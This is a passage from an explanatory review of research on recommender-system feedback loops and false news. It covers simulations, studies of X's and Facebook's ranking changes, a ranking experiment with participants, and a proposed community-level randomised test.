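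More exploration weakens the effect but reduces clicks. If the recommender showed the less successful side 25% of the time instead of 5%, a reader whose feed is mostly in favour would average 0.4 instead of 0.6 and click on 60% of articles instead of 77%.

The extreme results depend partly on having only two kinds of article. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics*, simulated 500 users and varied the number of positions available. With two extreme positions, opinions became highly polarised. When the simulation included a neutral third position, that position took over and opinions moved towards the middle.

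Davidson and Ye's recommender uses what each user has liked and watched, as well as what is popular with everyone. In one run with 21 positions, users saw a broad mixture for about the first 800 of 1,000 steps. Then the recommender began showing everyone content with a nearly neutral position of 0.1. When Davidson and Ye made the recommender favour its top choices more strongly, no position took over in the run they show, and more users ended up with extreme opinions. A takeover was most likely when the recommender gave more weight to general popularity than to individual tastes and counted only recent likes.

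In Davidson and Ye's model, a takeover across all users usually reduces polarisation, because neutral content appeals to the most people. This does not necessarily limit false news, since a false story can have broad appeal without being politically extreme. The model does not distinguish true from false content. It also counts likes from all users together, so different content rarely takes over in different communities.

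Users may also resist by clicking less when they notice their opinions changing. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) compares three clicking policies for a user who starts with an opinion of −1 and keeps receiving articles at +1. With the settings in the main test, a user who always clicks ends up at about 0.38, on the other side of the issue. A user who clicks less and less returns to −1 but eventually stops reading anything the platform recommends. A user who cuts back only when their opinion has moved more than 0.1 from where it started ends each period within that limit and still reads some articles. This third policy scores best on a measure that rewards both reading and keeping one's original opinion.

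These results assume that opinions drift back when people stop clicking. In Rossi and colleagues' model, headlines alone can change opinions, so ignoring an article would protect the reader only by giving the recommender less to learn from. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X also gives some reason to doubt this assumption, because the views of people who left the ranked feed didn't measurably change. Someone who believes a false story may also see no reason to go back to their earlier opinion.

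### One story, one theme or every feed

"Takeover" can mean several things in these models:

| | In one user's feed | Across all users |
|---|---|---|
| **One item** | The same few items keep returning, as in Jiang and colleagues' simulation | One story gets most of the platform's clicks, as in the two-story example |
| **One theme** | Different posts share a subject or a position, as in the models by Kalimeris and colleagues and Rossi and colleagues | Everyone sees content with the same position, as in Davidson and Ye's run |

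A story with a million clicks must have reached many people, since hardly anyone clicks on the same story repeatedly, but it may still be a small part of each person's feed. If everyone's ten-item list contains the same false story, that story has reached the whole platform but fills only a tenth of each list. In the 2025 shopping simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, purchases across all users became more concentrated on a few items even as each person's purchases became more varied.

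With false news, a theme is more likely than a single post to take over a user's feed. A false claim about a vaccine can appear in hundreds of posts by different people, and a user could see it all day without seeing the same post twice. The items in Jiang and colleagues' model can also represent categories. A constant supply of new posts makes it hard for one post to last, but it doesn't limit a category that keeps receiving new posts.

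None of these studies shows a single false story filling one person's feed. Jakobsen and colleagues come closest, because they label items as false and include feedback loops partly to capture "the dominance of misinformation in a user's feed". But they count all false items together. Even popularity ranking gave those items only a little more than their share of recommendations on average.

### What stops a takeover

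The simplest way to limit the feedback loop is a rule against showing anyone the same post twice. Suppose the two-story platform has 10,000 users and each sees a story at most once. The false story may spread faster at first, but if everyone eventually sees both, it gets about 1,200 clicks and the true story about 1,000. The false story's share of clicks is then 54.5%, the same as in the static test, and the loop has changed only the order in which people saw the stories. The false story could keep a larger lead if many people stopped scrolling before they reached the true one.

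Rules that favor newer posts limit how long one post can stay on top. Under the Reddit formula that Moehring studied, a post 50 hours older than its competitor would need 10,000 times as many net votes to rank as high. Newer posts could still repeat an older post's claim.

Giving old clicks less weight, which is different from retiring old posts, can make a takeover faster. In the two-story example, old clicks slow the change because they keep counting for both stories. Suppose instead that clicks lose weight with age, so that the total is never worth more than 1,000 fresh clicks. Starting from an even split, the false story would reach a 99% share after about 27,000 more clicks, instead of hundreds of billions. This fits Davidson and Ye's finding that a short memory for likes made takeover more likely.

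If people got bored with the false story, which is in the lead, and its click rate fell below 10%, the true story would begin to catch up. But people may get bored with one post without getting bored with its whole theme, and a recommender can learn to avoid whatever bores the user, as the ones in Jiang and colleagues' simulation did.

Diversity limits, such as X's penalty for repeated posts by one author, act directly on the feed. TikTok checks that consecutive videos differ from each other, according to Davidson and Ye. A feed that alternated between vaccine rumours and cat videos could pass such a check even though half its posts were rumours. A cap of two posts in every ten on any one claim would be stricter, but the platform would first have to recognise when differently worded posts make the same claim.

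## Whether the loop shows up on real platforms

Every takeover described so far happened in a model. On real platforms, researchers can rarely observe a whole feedback loop, so most study one link at a time. In a 2023 review of this research for Tech Policy Press, *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani divide the loop into three links: what people engage with affects what they see, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. They found evidence for each link in at least some settings, but no study that had measured all three together on a real recommender.

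The findings are hard to combine because researchers measure different things. In work on "filter bubbles", for example, one team measured how far people's opinions differed from those of their contacts, another measured how often people visited news sites that opposed their politics, and a third measured the average political slant of recommended YouTube videos. If YouTube's recommendations moved a little to the right, nobody could work out from these studies how much users' opinions would follow.

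### From reactions to the next feed

The first link is the least controversial, because recommenders are designed to respond to what people do. Researchers often test it with artificial accounts. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 such tests. The researchers first exposed each account to Democratic or Republican content, then recorded what TikTok recommended, for a total of more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks. The recommendations differed systematically between the two kinds of account, and the effect differed by party. The study examined the partisanship of the recommended content, not its accuracy.

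Artificial accounts follow a fixed script. Stray and colleagues warn that this can make a recommender look more extreme than it is for real users, as it did in Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' simulation.

The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues avoids this problem because it involved real users. People kept following accounts they had followed while using the ranked feed, so what they saw at first affected what they saw later. This would happen even if X never retrained its model.

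### From the feed to beliefs and back

The second link is harder to establish. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* describes an experiment in which a browser extension reordered people's feeds on X. Changing how much hostile political content they saw changed their feelings about the opposing party within days. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain put the shift at two degrees on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer", which measures warmth towards a group, and compared it to about three years of natural change.

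Feeling colder towards a party is different from believing a false claim. The closest evidence on false claims comes from a Facebook and Instagram experiment in which Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed most posts from untrustworthy sources for three months and found no measurable change in belief.

Stray and colleagues suggest that feeds could still matter when average effects are small, because a few people might change a lot or everyone might change slowly after seeing the same themes for years. If 2% of users moved by half a standard deviation and nobody else moved, for example, the average change would be 0.01 standard deviations, far too small for most experiments to detect.

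The third link, from beliefs to engagement, is the weakest of the three in the review. People prefer material that agrees with them, but they don't strongly avoid the rest. In one study the review cites, visitors to white supremacist websites were also heavy readers of the *New York Times*, and were twice as likely as Yahoo News readers to open it in a given month. They may have picked out articles that suited them, or arrived through a post mocking the newspaper. Researchers also can't easily test cause and effect here, because they would have to change people's beliefs first.

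Small effects at each link would make the loop weak, because the effects multiply. If we could measure all three links in comparable units, and each passed on a fixed share of any change it received, the loop's overall effect would be the product of those three shares.

| Share passed on by each link | Returned after one trip round the loop | Total change, if the first change was 1 |
|---|---|---|
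| 30% | 2.7% | 1.03 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.14 |
| 80% | 51.2% | 2.05 |
| 95% | 85.7% | 7.01 |

Even if studies show that every link exists, the loop could therefore add 3% to a change or multiply it by seven. To tell which, researchers need to measure the size of each link in the same way.

False news can also spread through a shorter loop, without changing anyone's mind, if people click on a story because it is surprising and the platform then shows it to more people. Stray and colleagues want studies to include beliefs because they would care little about a loop that changed nobody's thinking. But the shorter loop is enough for measuring how far false news travels, and weak evidence on persuasion doesn't count against it.

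### Replies to disagreeable posts on X

In one version of the shorter loop, people reply to posts they dislike, and the ranker learns that such posts draw replies and shows people more of them. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this loop among 715 US users of X in September and October 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that captured their "For You" feed and the posts from accounts they followed.

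A language model then labelled the posts for 19 basic values from a standard theory in psychology, such as tradition, caring and societal security. For each value, Epstein and colleagues estimated whether posts from followed accounts were more or less likely to appear in the ranked feed if they expressed it. They correlated these estimates with each user's own ranking of the values. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

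| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they followed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| What the ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that shared their values, but the ranking tended to favour posts that expressed other values (average correlation −0.15). In a repeat of the study, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch is well supported only for Democrats.

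Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, but X gave them a large weight. If the rest were all likes, and the ranker's predictions matched these proportions, replies would have supplied about two-thirds of the points under the 2023 weights and about 40% under the August 2026 weights.

However, the data don't show the loop itself. The researchers recorded reactions during the 24 hours after they captured the feeds, so those reactions can't have affected what the feeds contained. Only 149 people contributed the 961 reactions, and about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies, which is very little evidence for comparing how two parties reply across 19 values.

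The gap between the parties also has a simpler possible explanation. Epstein and colleagues appear to have estimated one set of amplification figures for all users. By those figures, the ranking most favoured posts expressing values such as tradition and obeying rules, and it demoted posts expressing caring and concern for others. If Democrats give tradition and rules a lower priority, a ranker that favoured such posts for everybody would fit their values less well, even if it learned nothing from their replies. The researchers also found that overall engagement on X fitted Republicans' values better. They describe their findings as consistent with a loop and say that the mechanism still needs a causal test.

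The study also provides little evidence about false news, because it measured values and inferred confrontation from replies, without rating how angry the posts were or whether they were true. A post about border security can be accurate and still provoke people who disagree with it. In Li and Gao's data, links to low-credibility sources drew fewer replies than links to mainstream ones, but engagement with misleading posts that had Community Notes depended less on quick reactions than engagement with similar posts did. A loop driven by arguments might therefore help false claims that people want to correct while doing little for unreliable websites.

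X may already have weakened this loop. In a response included in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, and that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. He said that in July 2026 X gave the predictor a "15x boost" for posts by friends, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X did not comment.

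Bier's account is the most direct support for the link from replies to the next feed, since he could see X's internal data. The size of the cut he claimed is harder to assess because he did not say how X defined ragebait, over what period it measured the change, or whether anything else changed at the same time. The code that X published in August raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. If this is the change Bier meant, it would have reduced ragebait mainly by moving friends' posts above it, since a reply to a stranger's post still counted ten times as much as a like.

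### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook changed its feed to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". The update put much more weight on shares and reactions, much like raising η, the extra weight on likes and shares in the model by Germano and colleagues. Because it changed the feed for everyone at once, it could also have affected what friends shared and what publishers wrote. The three-month experiment by Guess and colleagues could not capture those effects.

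In a 2025 working paper, Germano and colleagues used surveys to look for political effects. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups changed over the same period. If the share of people with strong political positions rose by six percentage points among those more exposed to Facebook and by one point among everyone else, the estimated effect would be five points. The method cancels out anything that affects both groups equally.

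| | Italy: political position | Italy: dislike of other parties | US: political position |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed group | People who used the internet to form political opinions | Same | Facebook users |
| Comparison group | People who did not | Same | Users of other social media |
| Responses | 26,558 | 14,837 | 11,234 |
| Before the update | 36% not moderate | 1.21 on average | 19% not moderate |
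| Estimated effect | +4.6 points | +0.067 | +7.2 points |
| In standard deviations | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The middle column shows affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards others. The working paper's text gives this effect as about 0.9 standard deviations, but its table implies a modest 0.12 (an estimate of 0.067 divided by a standard deviation of 0.57). The American estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about half a point to 14 points.

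Germano and colleagues found no sign that the Italian groups' political positions were moving apart before the update. The gap became statistically significant in the third month after it, which would fit an effect that builds up over time. The timing could also reflect Italy's March 2018 election, since a campaign could affect people who follow politics online differently from those who rely on television.

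The researchers tried to rule this out by dropping the interviews from January to March, and the estimates grew slightly. But the analysis still included the months just after the vote, when its effects on attitudes may have been strongest. In the simplest version of the analysis, affective polarisation rose by 0.126 among people who did not use the internet to form opinions, and by an additional 0.049 among those who did. Something other than the feed was evidently moving Italian opinion during those months, and by more than the effect attributed to Facebook.

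The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook. About 60% of Italians used it, so many people in the comparison group must have had the new feed too, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate. "Moderate" covers the centre, centre-left and centre-right, so someone who moved from "centre-right" to "right" no longer counted as moderate.

The American survey identifies Facebook users directly and uses a stricter definition, counting only people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative. But it has just three rounds of interviews on each side of the update, spread from January 2016 to July 2019. Facebook users may have reacted differently from users of other platforms to other political events in those years. When Germano and colleagues kept only the two rounds nearest to the update on each side, the effect was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

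Facebook also reduced the weight of interactions between people who were not friends, which made feeds more personal. The surveys can't separate the effect of this change from the effect of the extra weight on shares. They also don't record what anyone saw, which is the middle step of the loop, so they compare a change in the ranking directly with a change in opinion.

The evidence is even weaker for false news. Germano and colleagues mention leaked reports suggesting that the update increased misinformation, but none of the survey questions they analysed were about whether people had seen or believed a false claim. Accurate news can also move someone from "conservative" to "very conservative", so such a shift doesn't show that the person saw false news. The highlights of the published article fairly describe the surveys as "consistent with" the model, but its abstract makes the stronger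 claim that the update contributed to extremism.

### An experiment with a ranking that updates

Researchers can also build a small platform and run the loop with real people. D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, did this with a model close to the one by Germano and colleagues. (Germano and Gómez belong to both teams.)

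Participants saw a list of ten articles about one news event, two from each of five political positions between the far left and the far right. They clicked on one, read it, and said whether they would like or share it on social media. They did this for gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change.

In the first stage, 432 people saw the articles in random order. An article was about 9% more likely to get a click than an otherwise identical one a place lower. People with strong political views had a 47–50% chance of liking or sharing an article they had read, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

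Germano and colleagues left open how much position matters, and the figure of 1.09 helps answer that. Over ten places, it makes the top article about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as the bottom one. Over 20 places, the ratio would be about five, compared with 2,200 under the stronger of their two formulas and 1.47 under the weaker one. If people behave similarly on a real feed, the loop is much closer to the weaker version. Position could matter more on a real feed, though, because these participants had to pick one article from a short list, while someone on a phone may never scroll to the twentieth post.

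In the second stage, another 1,534 people used lists whose order depended on what earlier participants had done. Half the lists were ranked only by clicks and were the same for everyone. The other half were separate for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers, and a click followed by a like or share counted 101 times as much as a click alone. The team ran three lists of each kind for each topic, 24 in all, and participants made about 250 choices on each.

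| Average place in the list (1 is the top) | Far-left articles | Centrist articles | Far-right articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks only, same for everyone | 6.0 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| Likes and shares rewarded, left-leaning readers | 4.1 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| Likes and shares rewarded, right-leaning readers | 7.7 | 5.5 | 3.2 |

When the ranking counted only clicks, centrist articles rose to the top. When it used separate lists and rewarded likes and shares, left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist ones. Centrist readers' choices did not change significantly. As the model predicts, the loop can thus favour moderate or extreme content, depending on which reactions the ranking counts and which readers they come from.

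The simulations matched the experiment well in most respects. D'Ignazi and colleagues used behaviour from the first stage to predict how extreme people's choices would be for each topic and type of list. The correlation between the eight predictions and the eight results was 0.88, both for extremity and for polarisation. For the detailed pattern of who clicked on what, it was 0.97. The model got the order of the results right, including which topics would respond most. But a correlation can be high even if every prediction is too large or too small, and the researchers don't claim exact numerical accuracy. They also fitted the model to people doing the same task, so the match doesn't show that it would predict behaviour on Facebook.

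The statistical evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because people who used the same list influenced one another through it and their clicks were not independent. Extremism rose in all four topics, significantly in three, but the tests for significance counted each click as a separate observation. The results held when the team grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50. Comparing whole lists would be the safest test, but there were only three of each kind per topic. Even if all three lists of one kind scored higher than all three of the other, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 20.

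Two features of the design limit what the experiment can show about the loop. The team introduced personalisation and the reward together, so only the simulations separate their effects. Each participant also used just one list per topic, once. Their choices shaped what later readers saw, but nobody returned to a feed that had adapted to their own choices, so the experiment couldn't test whether tastes or beliefs change. The team also classified articles by their publisher's politics and didn't check whether the articles were true.

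### A test that could settle it

Stray and colleagues proposed a way to measure the full loop for individual users, with violent extremism on a video platform as their example. One experiment would use a browser extension to add clicks on extreme videos and see how the recommendations changed. A second would alter how extreme the feed was and survey people before and after. A third would follow the same people to see whether they then chose different videos. All three would use the same measure of extremity and run for perhaps six months.

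This would supply the consistent measurements that earlier research lacks. But the last step would leave some doubt about cause, since people might choose different videos out of habit, with no change in belief. The experiments would also miss changes in what friends share and what publishers produce, because they would alter the feeds of scattered individuals.

The closest study to a full test so far has the same gap. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or one of five alternative rankings, on three platforms at once, for six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives reduced affective polarisation on average. A browser extension re-ranked the feeds on participants' desktop computers, while the platforms kept training their own models on everyone's behaviour.

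A decisive study of false news would assign different ranking rules to whole communities, such as countries, language groups or regions whose users mostly follow one another. Because everyone in a community would have the same rule, the results would include stories passed on by friends and articles that local publishers write to suit the ranking. The study would therefore detect a large effect on the platform even if the effect on individuals were small.

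The experiment would need many communities, because people in the same one resemble each other and react to the same events. If community membership explained 1% of the variation in an outcome, a million users in 100 communities of 10,000 would provide about as much information as 9,900 people assigned individually. The same million users in four communities of 250,000 would provide only as much as about 400. Randomly assigning many communities would also address the problem with the Italian data, since a place holding an election would be equally likely to be assigned any rule.

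Each rule would need its own model, trained only on behaviour in its own communities. In an ordinary platform experiment, the groups may share a model. If 1% of users get a new rule and everyone's clicks train the same model, 99% of the training data comes from people under the old rule, so any loop the new rule might have started hardly develops.

To show that the loop causes a difference, the study would compare three arms. The first would have a chronological feed. The second and third would rank posts by predicted engagement, but the second arm's model would train on reactions to its own recommendations, and the third arm's only on reactions to posts shown at random. Both models would train equally often and on the same number of reactions. The invented figures below show the share of views that go to false claims.

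| | First week | After a year, no loop | After a year, loop through retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Engagement, trained on random showings | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Engagement, trained on its own showings | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.0% |

A static test would give the same result in the second and third columns. If both engagement arms rose together, a change in users or publishers would be the more likely cause. To check for the change in supply that Clementson describes, the researchers could count false claims among all new posts in each community as well as among the posts people saw.

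The study would have to run for many months, because publishers need time to adapt and some early effects may fade as people get used to a new feed. Three months would be too short, because the gap in political positions in the Italian surveys only became detectable at about that point.

Fact-checkers would have to label individual claims as true or false, not rate publishers or measure anger or partisanship. They should judge a random sample of what people saw in each arm, without knowing which arm it came from. If they checked only popular stories, they would find more falsehoods wherever false stories had gone viral and miss the less popular ones. If 1% of views went to false claims, a sample of 10,000 views would contain about 100. A doubling in another arm would be obvious, but a rise to 110 could easily be chance, so detecting small effects would take far more checking. Regular surveys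 on the same claims would show whether people also came to believe them.

Only a platform could run all of this. Outsiders with a browser extension can reorder a feed, but they can't retrain the platform's model or change what a whole country sees. Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* points out that companies have become less willing to cooperate. Outside researchers could run a smaller version on Bluesky, where anyone can publish a feed, or scale up the kind of list that D'Ignazi and colleagues built and ask people to return every day. Neither would reproduce the incentives that publishers face on a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

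The ethical problem is that one arm might expose whole communities to more false news for a year. Stray and colleagues suggest that experimenters could test only feeds that are less extreme than the existing one. For false news, nobody can be sure in advance which ranking rule is safer. Untrustworthy content rose under Facebook's chronological feed, for example. The study would therefore need a rule for stopping early. But platforms already change their rankings for everybody without such a safeguard. X could get much of this evidence from its next change to the reply weight if it introduced the change in a randomly chosen half of its markets, kept the two models separate and let outside fact-checkers sample both.
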